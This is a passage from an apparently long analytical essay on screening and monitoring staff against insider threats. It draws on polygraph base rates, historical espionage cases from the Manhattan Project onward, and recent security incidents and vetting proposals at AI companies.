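Doctors face a similar problem when they screen for a rare disease, but they can usually follow a doubtful result with a better test. Agencies have no better test for spies, so the committee advised that if they use the polygraph at all, a failed test should lead only to further investigation. SEAD 4 now bars officials from acting against someone solely on an examiner's reading of the charts.

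The committee did see some value in the polygraph. The prospect of a test may put off bad applicants, and people sometimes confess during one. Both benefits are possible even if the machine is inaccurate, as long as people believe it is accurate.

However, the committee warned that agencies could lose highly skilled people, either because a false alarm casts suspicion on them or because they fear one will. At a weapons laboratory with 1,000 scientists, the sensitive setting would put about 160 loyal ones under suspicion to find perhaps one spy. Some would leave, and training new nuclear weapons designers takes a long time. The Department of Energy later narrowed its programme from more than 20,000 employees to between 2,000 and 2,500, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy*.

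Background checks look for risk factors such as debts and foreign relatives, but millions of Americans have these, and hardly any of them are spies. An adjudicator who denies clearance to everyone with a particular risk factor will reject mostly loyal people, even if spies are several times more likely to have it.

### Spies who already had clearances

The Defense Department set up a research centre, PERSEREC, in 1986, after the arrest of John Walker, a Navy radioman who had spied for 20 years. PERSEREC's fullest public study, *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015* (Herbig, 2017), compiles data on 209 Americans involved in espionage or related offences. When they began, 138 of them, about two thirds, had already passed the government's vetting and held a security clearance. Another 62 had no clearance, and the status of the other nine is unknown.

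Most spies who held clearances probably became disloyal after they were vetted, which would mean there was nothing yet to find. Among those who started spying after 1990, more than half were at least 40, an age when most people are well into a career. ClearanceJobs, summarising research on insiders, likewise concluded that people rarely enter government service intending to spy. Kendall Myers and Ana Montes were exceptions. Cuban intelligence recruited Myers and then told him to look for a job with access to secrets, and he went on to hold Top Secret clearance at the State Department. Montes trained in Cuba in 1985 before becoming the Defense Intelligence Agency's leading analyst on the country. Vetting failed to detect the commitment each of them had already made.

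Among the 67 people who began spying after 1990, money was a motive for 28%, down from 45% in the 1980s, and 68% received no payment. Divided loyalties were the second most common motive, at 22%, followed by grievances and the wish to please someone. Sixty per cent volunteered. Investigators can look for debts and foreign ties before hiring someone, but a grievance against an employer usually develops on the job.

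The process also relies on people to report honestly about themselves. Benjamin Bishop, a 59-year-old contractor with Top Secret clearance at a US military headquarters in Hawaii, began an affair with a 27-year-old Chinese student and gave her classified information. He reported her as a foreign contact, as the rules required, but changed her name to a man's. An automated search of his bank or police records would have been unlikely to reveal the change.

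The 62 people without clearances are also relevant to AI projects. Twenty-one worked with an accomplice who had access, and ten relied on what they remembered from earlier access. People who leave still know what they learned, even after their clearance is withdrawn.

Herbig's figures can't show how well vetting works overall. They include only people who were discovered and omit would-be spies whom investigators rejected or whom the questionnaire discouraged from applying. They also lack a comparison group of loyal staff. Because so many people with access to secrets hold a clearance, many spies would hold one even if vetting stopped most bad applicants.

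*A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* (Bunn and Sagan, 2014), a study of failures at nuclear sites and elsewhere, warns managers not to assume that background checks have solved the insider problem. One reason it gives is that employees can be coerced. In Belfast in 2004, thieves kidnapped the families of two bank managers, forced the managers to open a vault that no manager could open alone, and took £26 million. Prosecutors later accused one of the managers of taking part willingly, but a court acquitted him.

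### Bruce Ivins and the warning signs nobody acted on

In 2001 someone posted letters containing anthrax to American journalists and politicians, and five people died. The Justice Department concluded in 2008 that the sender was Bruce Ivins, an Army microbiologist who had worked on anthrax vaccines for decades. Ivins killed himself before prosecutors could charge him, so no court has tested the evidence.

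Whether or not Ivins was guilty, his employer missed signs that he was unwell. In an email to a colleague, he described his growing paranoia and imagined a headline about himself: "Paranoid man works with deadly anthrax." Nobody reported it. *Risky Business*, from the nuclear security non-profit NTI, recounts a talk on the case by the psychiatrist Ronald Schouten. On his clearance forms, Ivins had written question marks beside questions about depression and multiple personality disorder, and no one followed up. His therapists sent letters that should have raised concern, but officials didn't read them because of their "length and illegibility".

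The Ivins case is one of several that Bunn and Sagan (2018), in *A Worst Practices Guide to Preventing Leaks, Attacks, Theft, and Sabotage*, list from their later book on insiders. Schouten and the terrorism scholar Jessica Stern wrote that book's chapter on Ivins. The 2014 guide explains more fully why colleagues stay silent, using the case of Nidal Hasan, an Army psychiatrist who killed thirteen people at Fort Hood in 2009. Hasan had openly defended suicide bombing for years and was bad at his job, but his official reviews remained positive. His superiors knew that removing him would take a lot of paperwork and that the Army was short of psychiatrists. He was also about to transfer to another base.

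Expertise can also protect someone from being reported. A laboratory that reports its leading anthrax researcher may lose years of work, and an AI company with only two engineers who understand its training code would have the same reason not to report one of them. Schouten warned that a shrinking pool of skilled workers makes insider threats worse. Colleagues who admire a scientist can also put odd behaviour down to brilliance or overwork. Bunn and Sagan use the term "halo effect" for the wider tendency to assume that well-liked people are trustworthy.

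Warning signs are easier to recognize in hindsight, though. Bunn and Sagan cite a study of computer sabotage in which 97% of the culprits had already worried a supervisor or colleague, but harmless employees can worry people too. If one employee in a thousand is a saboteur and 10% of harmless staff worry somebody at some point, only about one in a hundred of the worrying employees is dangerous. A manager who dismissed them all would lose a tenth of the workforce, no doubt including some gifted people who are merely peculiar. Reading a therapist's letter or asking about a question mark is far less drastic, and in Ivins's case it might have been enough to get him away from the anthrax and into treatment.

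### Cleared staff who can't do the job

None of SEAD 4's thirteen guidelines covers the applicant's competence at the work. The one on computers applies to people who break the rules for using them, and the one on protected information may apply to people who are habitually careless. Neither would screen out an honest and careful novice who might set the wrong permissions on a server. A clearance may lower p in the formula for expected loss, though nobody has measured well by how much, but it has very little effect on e.

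An employer that needs cleared staff therefore has to test skill separately. If it chooses the best engineer and then applies for a clearance, it will wait about eight months at Top Secret level, and the clearance may be denied. Hiring only people who already have clearances avoids the wait, but it limits the search to those whom an earlier employer chose to sponsor, often for quite different work. In a small field, that could mean hiring someone much less skilled. For a post where a mistake could expose the model weights, the wait may be worthwhile, provided that someone competent guards the weights in the meantime.

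## Los Alamos: hiring scientists whom security officers distrusted

In 1943, the United States had to choose between skill and trust in staffing the Manhattan Project, its secret programme to build the first atomic bombs. The project needed physicists, and many of the best had left-wing pasts or had recently arrived from abroad. People who want a state-run AI project often cite the Manhattan Project. In November 2024, for example, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to build AGI.

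### Why Groves cleared Oppenheimer

In February 1943 General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, chose the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer to direct Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that would design the atomic bomb. Oppenheimer had only an interim clearance. The National Counterintelligence Center's *Security and the Manhattan Project* lists the security officers' objections: he had given fairly regularly to Communist-backed causes, in one case until spring 1942, and his wife, brother and sister-in-law were former Communists. By this account he never joined the party, though some historians think he did.

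Boris Pash, an Army counterintelligence officer who was investigating Soviet spying at Berkeley, reported on 29 June that Oppenheimer "may still be connected with the Communist Party". He said Groves could replace Oppenheimer, train a deputy who could take over, or warn Oppenheimer and watch him. Pash recommended the warning, along with two counterintelligence agents posing as bodyguards. He expected Oppenheimer to cooperate to protect his reputation and the honour that a working bomb would bring.

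On 20 July Groves ordered the clearance "without delay, irrespective of the information which you have", because Oppenheimer was "absolutely essential to the project". He later justified this in two different ways. In 1947 he told the Secretary of War that he had studied the record and thought Oppenheimer "fundamentally a loyal American citizen", which implies that p, the chance of a breach, was low. In his memoir, excerpted in Isegoria's *He had had almost no administrative experience of any kind*, he wrote that Oppenheimer's "potential value outweighed any security risk", which could be true even if p was fairly high.

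Groves also told the Secretary that no agency "whose sole responsibility was military security" would have cleared Oppenheimer. This seems right, and it matters for how an employer sets up its vetting, because a security office is blamed if it lets in a spy but not if the bomb is late. Groves was responsible for both security and the schedule, and he had orders to save even a single day if he could. He also read the original evidence himself because, as he explained in *Testimony in the Matter of J. Robert Oppenheimer*, security officers on such a technical project often could not tell what was significant.

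Los Alamos made exceptions for others besides Oppenheimer. The *MPC Minutes* (1943) of the Military Policy Committee, the small group that oversaw the project, record a system of "vouching" there. It was meant to admit, presumably on the word of colleagues, a "large number" of essential people who could not get a proper clearance.

### Compartments and open meetings

Groves relied heavily on compartmentation, which limited each person to the information their job required. He called it "the very heart of security" and thought it also made people work harder by keeping them from indulging their curiosity about everything else. His staff split up factory blueprints and orders for raw materials so that few people could guess the overall purpose.

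Groves first planned to put the scientists at Los Alamos in uniform, but according to *The Manhattan Project*, the physicists Robert Bacher and Isidor Rabi, whom Oppenheimer badly wanted to recruit, thought military command unsuited to research. The laboratory stayed civilian. Oppenheimer then started a weekly colloquium where scientists discussed each other's problems. According to the Department of Energy's *Scientists and Security*, Groves complained that people were discussing too much of the overall project, Oppenheimer replied that the meetings raised morale, and they agreed to admit scientists but not technicians.

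Groves let the people who had to solve the hardest problems talk freely with each other, as Oppenheimer wanted. In return, Oppenheimer accepted fences, censored mail and strict limits on travel, which closed the laboratory off from the outside world. Groves also kept his ban on discussing production schedules and engineering details from other sites, although Los Alamos needed some of that information.

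Critics thought compartmentation wasted a great deal of time. Edward Condon, a physicist from Westinghouse, left Los Alamos after a month and said the policy was like working "with three hands tied behind your back". Leo Szilard, a physicist at the project's Chicago laboratory, told Congress that without it the United States could have had the bomb eighteen months earlier. Szilard was hardly neutral. In *Groves Seeks Evidence, July 4, 1945*, a letter to a British official, Groves had asked for material on Szilard's attitude to security. James Franck, another émigré physicist in Chicago, is more persuasive because he conceded that the Army had to be strict, but still thought the "stiff price" included wasted talent and lost time.

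Some carelessness persisted under all these rules. Night patrols at Los Alamos confiscated about thirty unsecured documents a week.

### Fuchs, Hall and Greenglass

Wellerstein (2015) points out in *Why spy?* that Groves's security force, for all its snooping, did not catch a single spy at Los Alamos. At least three people there had got through the checks and were passing secrets to the Soviet Union.

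Klaus Fuchs was a Communist agitator in Germany before fleeing to Britain in 1933. The physicist Rudolf Peierls hired him for the British bomb project in 1941. Spartacus Educational's *Klaus Fuchs* quotes Peierls explaining that most competent theorists were already busy. Coldspur's *The Mysterious Affair at Peierls (Part 2)* argues that Fuchs started in May, months before the formal checks ended, and that some staff at MI5, Britain's security service, were later horrified. MI5 had known since 1934 of a German consular report that he was a Communist, but tended to discount it because it came from the Nazis. According to the BBC, the MI5 officer Roger Hollis saw nothing to suggest that Fuchs was "in any way likely to be engaged in espionage activity".

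When Fuchs came to America in 1943, Groves accepted a British assurance that the whole visiting team had clearance. Fuchs was already a spy by then; the National Archives' *Klaus Fuchs, atom spy* dates his offer to the Russians to 1942. He spied for ideological reasons and hid it so well that his Los Alamos colleagues were astonished to find out. American codebreakers eventually exposed him by reading Soviet cables, and in 1950 a British court sentenced him to 14 years.

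Theodore Hall was a Harvard physics student when Los Alamos hired him at 18. Kirkus Reviews' 1997 review of *Bombshell*, a book about him, notes that he passed his security check easily, although his sympathy for the Soviet Union was obvious. But even a perfect check might not have caught him, because he seems to have decided to spy only after he arrived. According to Bunk's *One Brother Gave the Soviets the A-Bomb. The Other Got a Medal*, by the summer of 1944, with Germany in retreat, Hall had begun to fear that the bomb's real target was the Soviet Union. He later explained that an American monopoly on the bomb would have been dangerous. Wellerstein somewhat doubts this explanation, which came decades later, and suspects that the ego of a clever 19-year-old played a part.

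The FBI questioned Hall in 1951, but he admitted nothing. Prosecutors could not use the decoded cables without revealing that America could read them, and Hall never faced charges (Gusterson, 2023).

David Greenglass, an Army machinist, had belonged to the Young Communist League, as had his wife. The officers who cleared him either missed this or disregarded it. His brother-in-law, Julius Rosenberg, recruited him through his wife in 1944, so family loyalty probably mattered as well as politics, and he also took some money. He supplied rough sketches of parts he had worked on for the plutonium bomb. Groves's rule against technicians at the colloquium didn't prevent this, because Greenglass drew what he saw in his own workshop. Compartmentalization would not have kept Fuchs from the most valuable secrets either, since his job was to help design the bomb.

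Surveillance worked better at Berkeley and Chicago, where agents found spies by watching local Communists and Soviet officials. Klehr and Haynes, in *The Untold Story of the First U.S.-Based Nuclear Spy*, describe how the FBI and Army intelligence identified Clarence Hiskey, a project chemist, during the war. At Los Alamos, Fuchs and Greenglass handed their papers to Harry Gold, an inconspicuous courier whom nobody was watching, and never had to meet a Soviet official there.

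The checks flagged Oppenheimer, who has never been shown to have spied, and passed Fuchs, Hall and Greenglass, who did spy. Better checks of the same kind would not have solved the problem. All three spies had the left-wing ties that officers were looking for, so a strict rule against such ties might well have excluded them. But it would also have excluded Oppenheimer, and probably many of the people who were admitted because colleagues vouched for them. Like the polygraph, such a rule would probably have caught far more loyal people than spies.

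### How much time the spies saved

Estimates of the time that spying saved the Soviet bomb project mostly fall between one and two years. In November 1950 Gordon Dean, chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, estimated that Fuchs had saved the Soviets one to two years, according to a news report in Papers Past, *Great Help Given Russia by British Spy*. The Federation of American Scientists later cited estimates of about two years for all the Western scientists who spied. Gusterson's article gives about two years for Fuchs and Hall together, a figure the editors corrected from five. Wellerstein thinks such figures are very hard to establish because the Soviets didn't entirely trust the material and redid all the work.

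The historian David Holloway, in the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *David Holloway's Interview* (2018), gives reasons to think the spies mattered but were not decisive. The first Soviet bomb, tested in August 1949, essentially copied the American plutonium design. Fuchs also warned of a problem with plutonium that Soviet physicists could not have discovered because they had no samples. But the Soviet Union had excellent physicists, and its worst shortage was uranium. Igor Kurchatov, the project's scientific head, estimated that 100 tons of uranium oxide found in Germany saved a year on the first reactor. By 1951 more than 600,000 people worked on the programme, about half of them mining or looking for uranium.

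None of these figures measures Hall's or Greenglass's contribution separately. The Department of Energy's history treats Hall's reports as an important supplement to Fuchs's and a confirmation of them, while historians generally think Greenglass's sketches added little. If the British had rejected Fuchs, Moscow would still have had Hall's overlapping reports, so screening out one spy would probably have delayed the Soviets less than the totals suggest.

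### The hearing that removed Oppenheimer's clearance

In 1953 William Borden, a former congressional aide, wrote to the FBI that Oppenheimer was "more probably than not" a Soviet agent. *In the Matter of J. Robert Oppenheimer*, an edition of the hearing transcript, quotes the phrase. The Atomic Energy Commission suspended his clearance, and a three-member board heard the case in the spring of 1954. The board found him loyal but voted two to one against restoring his clearance. The Commission agreed, four to one, on 29 June, a day before his consulting contract was due to expire.

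The Commission's majority cited Oppenheimer's associations and "fundamental defects" in his character. Much of the case on character went back to August 1943, when he told Pash that a friend had been acting as a go-between for Soviet agents at Berkeley. He refused to name the friend, Haakon Chevalier, until Groves ordered him to. Chevalier taught French literature and probably never passed on any secrets. At the hearing, Oppenheimer admitted that he had made up part of the story. The board had also objected to his lack of enthusiasm for the hydrogen bomb, but the Commission's majority denied holding his opinions against him.

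Groves testified that he would not clear Oppenheimer "today", though he stood by his decision to clear him in 1943. The file was much the same, but in 1943 he had been able to consider what the project would lose without Oppenheimer. As he read the postwar Atomic Energy Act, officials had to refuse anyone who might reasonably be a danger, however useful that person was.

The Commission also had a political reason to refuse Oppenheimer clearance. A Federation of American Scientists newsletter (1954) relayed that the chairman of Congress's atomic energy committee would leave the matter alone if the Commission ruled against him, but might hold hearings if it cleared him.

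Many scientists took the Oppenheimer case as a warning that unwelcome advice could end a career. Hundreds at Los Alamos signed a protest. Vannevar Bush, who had led American wartime research, told the board that it seemed to be trying a man for his opinions, and Rabi said that if the government no longer wanted Oppenheimer's advice, it could simply stop asking for it. It is harder to show that scientists became less willing to advise the government. Rabi and the physicist Hans Bethe both testified for Oppenheimer and went on to serve on President Eisenhower's science advisory committee. The hearing may have done more to make advisers less frank and to deter younger scientists from volunteering, but there is little record of either effect. Oppenheimer at least stayed in the country, unlike the rocket scientist Qian Xuesen, who went to China in 1955 after losing his clearance.

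In December 2022, 55 years after Oppenheimer's death, Energy Secretary Jennifer Granholm vacated the Atomic Energy Commission's 1954 decision to revoke his security clearance. She found that the process had been flawed and had broken the Commission's own rules, and that later evidence had only confirmed his loyalty.

### How an AI company differs from wartime Los Alamos

Groves could risk hiring Oppenheimer partly because he had powers that no AI company has. His agents could follow suspects, read their mail and listen to their telephone calls. When the agents identified spies at Berkeley, the laboratory dismissed them and the Army drafted those it could, to keep them under observation in harmless posts. An AI company can monitor its own computers and dismiss employees, but a dismissed engineer may start at a competitor the following week.

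The Manhattan Project was almost the only place in America where a physicist could work on a bomb. Even so, Condon left, and the scientists Oppenheimer wanted made the Army drop its plan to put them in uniform. AI researchers can choose among several rich employers, so a company that treated its staff as Groves treated his would probably lose far more of them.

The biggest difference between the Manhattan Project and AI projects is in the secrets they protect. *Notes on Dark Sun*, a forum post about a history of the hydrogen bomb, compares the two races and notes that AI also has a physical bottleneck, in computing power. The comparison works fairly well for research methods, because someone who steals a training technique still needs chips and engineers, much as the Soviets still needed uranium and reactors after Fuchs had told them how the bomb worked. It works badly for model weights,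 because stealing those is closer to stealing a finished bomb that the thief can copy. The risk Groves took on a distrusted expert is therefore easier to defend for a researcher who has no access to the weights than for an engineer who runs the servers that store them.

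## How AI companies check and monitor their staff

AI companies have far less power over their staff than Groves had, but they can check people before hiring them, check some more closely before giving them sensitive access, and record what everyone does on company computers.

### Heavier checks for people with more access

*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 RAND framework by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues, introduced five security levels, SL1 to SL5. Each level describes the strongest attacker that a company's defences would probably stop. SL1 defences would stop amateurs, and SL2 defences professional hackers who make only a limited effort. SL3 is the first level that covers insiders, along with criminal gangs. SL4 and SL5 are meant to stop hackers working for powerful states, and SL5 should do so even when the theft is one of the state's top priorities. The framework's main recommendations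 on personnel are to set up a programme against insider threats and to give fewer people access to the weights.

The SL5 Task Force has since written a standard for the highest level. It proposes vetting, monitoring and access controls that get stricter as a person's access grows, according to Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent*, an article on a website about national security law. Just Security recommends much the same for all leading AI companies:

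| Who | What the company checks |
|---|---|
| Most staff | Citizenship or immigration status, and government lists of restricted people |
| Staff who use unreleased models, or test models for help with weapons or hacking | Also "substantive contacts" with certain countries |
| The few who could move raw weights or disable a model's safeguards | Also a detailed questionnaire and continuous vetting, judged by guidelines adapted from SEAD 4 |

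The phrase "substantive contacts" comes from US rules on arms exports. It covers regular travel to the countries in question, continuing contact with their agents or citizens, and business or financial ties there.

Grading the checks in this way reduces false positives. Suppose a company has 5,000 staff, of whom 100 can move the weights or switch off safeguards, and a thorough check wrongly flags 5% of trustworthy people. Checking all staff this thoroughly would wrongly flag about 250 people, while checking only the 100 would flag about five, few enough to investigate each case properly. The company also loses fewer applicants with lighter checks, since most never face a long questionnaire about their debts and relatives.

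A company has to restrict access before it can sensibly base its vetting on access, and the hard part is knowing who can see what. AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026) reports that former OpenAI employees and others familiar with the company described a single large store of code, where anyone with access could see the technical details of many projects unrelated to their own work. OpenAI replied that it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate stores with strict controls, and that the shared one doesn't contain the model weights. But if a junior engineer can read most of the company's methods, a light check based on their junior role is not enough.

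A scale based on access to model weights can also misclassify people with valuable knowledge. An engineer who works on training software may never access the weights but still learn methods that a competitor would pay a great deal for.

Senior executives are also hard to monitor, because they know more than almost anyone and the security staff who would have to question them work for them. Eric O'Neill, a former FBI counterintelligence operative, told Fortune that by the time a security officer raises concerns, an executive may be too emotionally involved with a suspected spy to listen (Ma, 2026, *The hottest job in AI right now may be counterintelligence*).

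### False identities and former intelligence officers

Before its stock market listing in November 2026, Anthropic told investors in a filing with the US securities regulator that it is a target of "individuals seeking employment under false identities" and expects this to continue. Constantin (2026), in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*, quotes the passage and reports that Anthropic also warns in the filing of states and competitors putting pressure on staff after they join. Anthropic told the Financial Times that it runs strict personnel vetting, access controls and insider-risk monitoring, but it did not say publicly how many applicants it rejects or why.

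According to its privacy notice for employees and contractors, Anthropic collects information such as passport, visa and driver's licence details, partly to verify identity. That should stop an applicant who invents a name. An impostor with a real person's documents is harder to catch. An employer would probably need to meet the applicant, compare their face with the photograph and call former colleagues on numbers the applicant didn't supply. These checks wouldn't expose a spy who applies under their own name.

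Both Anthropic and OpenAI have hired people who used to do this work for governments. In August 2025 OpenAI made Aristedes Mahairas, who had spent nearly 24 years at the FBI, its global head of corporate security, and it has since hired from the CIA. Paul Nakasone, a former director of the National Security Agency, sits on OpenAI's board. Anthropic has recruited from the US intelligence agencies for "internal risk" jobs, which involve monitoring its own staff. Its national security advisory council includes David Cohen, a former deputy director of the CIA.

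Revelio Labs, a company that tracks the job market, has counted counterintelligence recruitment at the AI companies. Ma gives these figures, which Reuters compiled:

| Company | 2024 | 2025 | 2026, to mid-November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 9 | 14 | 33 |
| OpenAI | – | 9 | 22 |
| Nvidia | – | – | 16 |

Ma treats the numbers as people hired, but the wording in *年薪百万，硅谷大厂急招反内鬼专家* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu, could also mean jobs advertised. Either way, the totals are small, and some of the growth must reflect how fast these companies have grown. Most of the jobs pay between $200,000 and $500,000 a year. Christopher Falkenberg, a former Secret Service agent who now runs a security firm, told Reuters that demand "outstrips the supply of people with relevant experience". The companies are therefore short of trusted experts both on their staff and among the people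 who check them.

Early in 2024, OpenAI advertised for an insider-risk investigator with at least three years' experience, at a salary of $140,000 to $275,000. By late 2026, according to Huxiu, it was advertising for a senior investigator with at least eight years' experience and a US security clearance, and offering up to $500,000 plus shares. Anthropic's insider-risk investigators look into both threats from employees and outside threats to them, and conduct "sensitive interviews" when necessary.

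These investigators spend much of their time using three kinds of software. The first collects security records from across the company in one place. The second monitors for confidential data leaving the network, for example in an email attachment. The third tracks each employee's usual activity and raises an alert when it changes, for example when someone who usually opens twenty files a day opens two thousand.

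In most industries, logging which files a person opened is enough. But an employee with access to an unreleased model can ask it for dangerous information that no file contains, so Just Security advises AI companies to also log what staff type into internal models and what the models return.

### What the government offers, and what California requires

A company can check an applicant's references and court records, but it can't find out whether the applicant's name has come up in an intercepted phone call, which the US government might know. National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, a White House directive from early June 2026, directs defence, energy and intelligence officials to work with any AI company that wants help protecting its strongest models, according to Just Security. The memorandum lists "assisting with personnel vetting" as one form of help.

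The offer is voluntary and leaves the details open. Just Security suggests that the government could keep its secret information and send the company only a recommendation about a person's access. This might be valuable for the few jobs with access to weights, but it could be slow, given how long the government takes to vet its own contractors. Companies may also get little in return. DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Nvidia spying allegations test Washington’s defenses against tech espionage* that military investigators say they already help firms guard against foreign spies, but some executives call that help one-sided.

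A recommendation without reasons would also be hard on anyone wrongly flagged. People who are refused a government clearance are generally entitled to written reasons and an appeal. An engineer would have neither if an AI company turned them down because an intelligence agency had privately advised against hiring them, and they might never learn if the agency had confused them with someone of the same name.

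Most of the leading AI companies are based in California, where the law makes it difficult for private investigators to vet job applicants in secret. Under the state's Investigative Consumer Reporting Agencies Act, an employer that orders a background report from an outside firm must tell the applicant in writing what the inquiry covers, get written permission, and let the applicant ask for a copy.

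Tom Lyons of the 2430 Group, which works against economic espionage, told the Senate Judiciary Committee that these duties can prevent companies from checking for foreign influence at all, because "a counterintelligence assessment is not something that should be shared with the employment candidate". He has a point about actual spies, who could learn from the report which of their contacts an investigator had noticed and which had stayed hidden.

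Nearly all applicants are honest, and a copy of the background report lets them correct mistakes. Just Security proposes that Congress override the disclosure rules only for a defined set of sensitive AI jobs. If Congress did so, it would make sense to replace the applicant's copy with an independent review, since otherwise nobody outside the investigation could spot an error. The law already allows companies to check applicants openly with their permission, and an applicant's refusal also gives the employer some information.

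### The recorder behind the television

In October 2026 federal agents arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi engineer at OpenAI, for allegedly hiding a recording device in one of the company's conference rooms. The charge is unproven, and this account is the prosecution's.

Alfozan joined OpenAI in July 2025. On about 30 September 2026, staff found a recorder concealed in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a television in a room where executives discussed unpublished research and company strategy. OpenAI concluded that the recorder had been there for about two days and that its contents were encrypted, according to the Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026). Security cameras had filmed Alfozan on several dates near the room, which he had no authority to enter.

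OpenAI apparently kept watching. On 5 October Alfozan went into the room and seemed to look behind the television. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Employee Charged Over Hidden Recording Device* (2026), citing the prosecutors' statement, reports that he left a bag in another room the same day, and that security staff opened it and found his wallet, his ID and a similar recorder. Agents arrested him four days later.

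The public court papers contain little about what OpenAI knew when it hired him. Prosecutors allege that he was in regular contact with a member of the Saudi royal family, who tried to recruit him for a new AI venture. They also allege that a Saudi military official paid for the engineer's wife and infant son to fly to Saudi Arabia in October, according to CBS News' *Ex-OpenAI engineer accused of planting bug in office*. A review of substantive contacts might have picked up his contact with the royal family if it began before July 2025 and he answered truthfully, but no check at hiring could have detected contact that began later. Under a graded system, an engineer with no special access might not have faced that review.

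His searches were probably the best chance to catch him sooner. Before the recorder appeared, he allegedly used an internal tool to ask repeatedly about OpenAI's buildings, meeting rooms, room sizes and calendars. AsiaOne reports that he also used an AI tool for employees to look up executives' visits to Saudi Arabia and who was likely to attend meetings with Saudi ministers.

A single search of this kind isn't suspicious, because people look up meeting rooms all day. If 1% of 5,000 employees searched for an executive room in a given month, an alert on every such search would flag 50 people. A rule that looked for repeated searches about executives by someone who had no meetings with them would flag far fewer. But it would miss planning done outside the company's systems. The FBI alleges that the engineer used his wife's AI chatbot to work out how to plant the device (Gioino, 2026, *FBI says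 an OpenAI engineer used his wife's AI chatbot*), and OpenAI would have had no record of those conversations.

A lock that opened only for people invited to the room might have prevented the incident. *OpenAI bugging case highlights AI's insider threat problem* (DiMolfetta and Croxton, 2026) reports that researchers similarly called for tighter limits on what employees can access. OpenAI says its recent actions show its security programme "doing its job". The device was found quickly, within about two days, but that depended on somebody looking behind a television.

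### Linwei Ding's year of uploads

Linwei Ding, a Chinese software engineer, joined Google in 2019. In January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted him on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. The secrets concerned the chips Google uses to train AI models and the software that makes thousands of them work together. Each espionage count carries up to 15 years in prison.

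Checks at hiring would almost certainly have found nothing. According to the indictment, Ding began copying files in May 2022, about three years after he joined Google. The following month, a Chinese technology company offered him the job of chief technology officer at about $14,800 a month. He later founded his own AI company in China, and he did not tell Google about the offer or his company.

For about a year he moved hundreds of confidential files to a personal account. He pasted the contents into the notes application on his work laptop, turned the notes into PDFs and uploaded those. Software that detects known confidential files leaving the network can miss copies like these because it treats them as new documents.

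Google did detect a later batch of files, which Ding uploaded to a second personal account in early December 2023 while he was in China. When an investigator asked about the upload, he said he had only wanted evidence of his own work. He signed a statement that he had deleted the files and assured the investigator that he had no plans to leave. Within a week he booked a one-way ticket to Beijing.

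Google finally caught him at the end of December, when it learned that he had given a talk at an investor conference in Beijing as the head of his own company. It cut off his access, searched the records of his network activity and found the year of earlier uploads. It also reviewed footage from its door cameras and saw that a colleague had been scanning his badge at the office entrance, so that he seemed to be at work in California while he was in China.

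Google therefore had the evidence but hadn't looked at it. If it had searched Ding's past uploads when the investigator first questioned him, it would have found the theft about three weeks sooner. It could also have become suspicious if it had routinely compared his badge scans with the location of his laptop. To stop him in 2022, Google would have needed software that detected an unusual volume of uploads to a personal account, whatever the files were called. None of these measures requires Google to consider Ding's character or nationality.

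Neither Ding nor Alfozan was convicted or accused of taking model weights, and both would probably have counted as ordinary engineers in a graded system. This gives companies some reason to monitor more employees than they vet most heavily. Extending monitoring software to one more employee costs little, whereas a deep background check takes up an investigator's time and tries the applicant's patience.

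### What monitoring does to the people being watched

Monitoring can change staff behaviour as well as catch thieves. Pierce, Snow and McAfee (2015), in *Cleaning House*, studied 392 American restaurants that installed software to alert managers to suspicious transactions. Theft by waiting staff fell by about a fifth and revenue rose by about 7%, mainly because existing staff changed their behaviour, not because managers replaced them. But small thefts are common in restaurants, and a waiter who stops stealing loses only a few dollars. Someone recruited by an intelligence service may have much more to gain, or may be acting out of fear for a relative.

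Monitoring appears to lower morale, though only by a fairly small amount on average. Siegel, König and Lazar (2022) combined dozens of studies in *The impact of electronic monitoring on employees' job satisfaction, stress, performance, and counterproductive work behavior*. Monitored workers were slightly less satisfied and slightly more stressed, with correlations of about 0.1, and performed no better. They also behaved slightly worse, such as by breaking rules or working slowly on purpose. That last result is a concern for employers worried about insiders, because a grievance is one of the most common motives for sabotage and leaks.

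Most of those studies looked at employers who measured how hard people worked. A log of who copied the model weights is much less intrusive than a count of keystrokes, so it may do less harm. But if even a few more people left, they could take a lot of skill with them, along with any secrets they remember.

*A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Electronic Performance Monitoring on Work Outcomes* (Ravid, White and colleagues, 2023) found better attitudes among workers where monitoring was more open and less invasive. Telling staff what the company records reveals little to a thief, who would expect monitoring anyway, and it may deter someone who is only tempted to steal.

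Some current proposals go well beyond monitoring company computers. The chief security officer of Verkada, which makes security cameras, recommends that companies whose work affects national security examine applicants' finances and social media, use lie detectors where necessary, and recheck employees' finances regularly. Lie detectors are the weakest of these ideas, because they would flag far more loyal people than spies, and since 1988 federal law has barred most private employers from using them on applicants. Regular checks for sudden debts are easier to defend for the hundred people who can move the weights, because debt can expose them to bribery or pressure. Checking the other 4,900 employees in the example would prevent very little while giving the company a great deal of information about their private lives.

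A company's leak investigation may extend to employees' personal phones. In the autumn of 2026, OpenAI dismissed three researchers in a leak investigation after security staff reportedly opened their personal phones and found disappearing messages to an outsider. The researchers deny leaking anything and wrote in an open letter that such dismissals were destroying the open culture OpenAI once valued. OpenAI says they broke clear rules on sensitive information. Whoever is right, colleagues who read about the case may now hesitate to discuss a problem with anyone outside their team, including people who could help solve it.

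Companies also have to weigh security against speed. AsiaOne reported that staff had warned OpenAI's leaders about lax controls since before ChatGPT launched in 2022, and that some came away thinking management cared more about keeping pace with competitors. In August 2026 the executive in charge of a new security effort moved a quarter of the company's production engineers onto it. Catching up this way takes many skilled engineers away from other work, but much of what they build should keep protecting the company even when it hires the wrong person.

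## Screening applicants for commitment to the mission

Background checks and monitoring reveal little about whether an engineer cares about a project's mission. Some AI organisations therefore try to judge commitment before they hire. They ask applicants about it, watch them work, consult people who know them, or offer pay so low that only a committed person would accept it.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI ask

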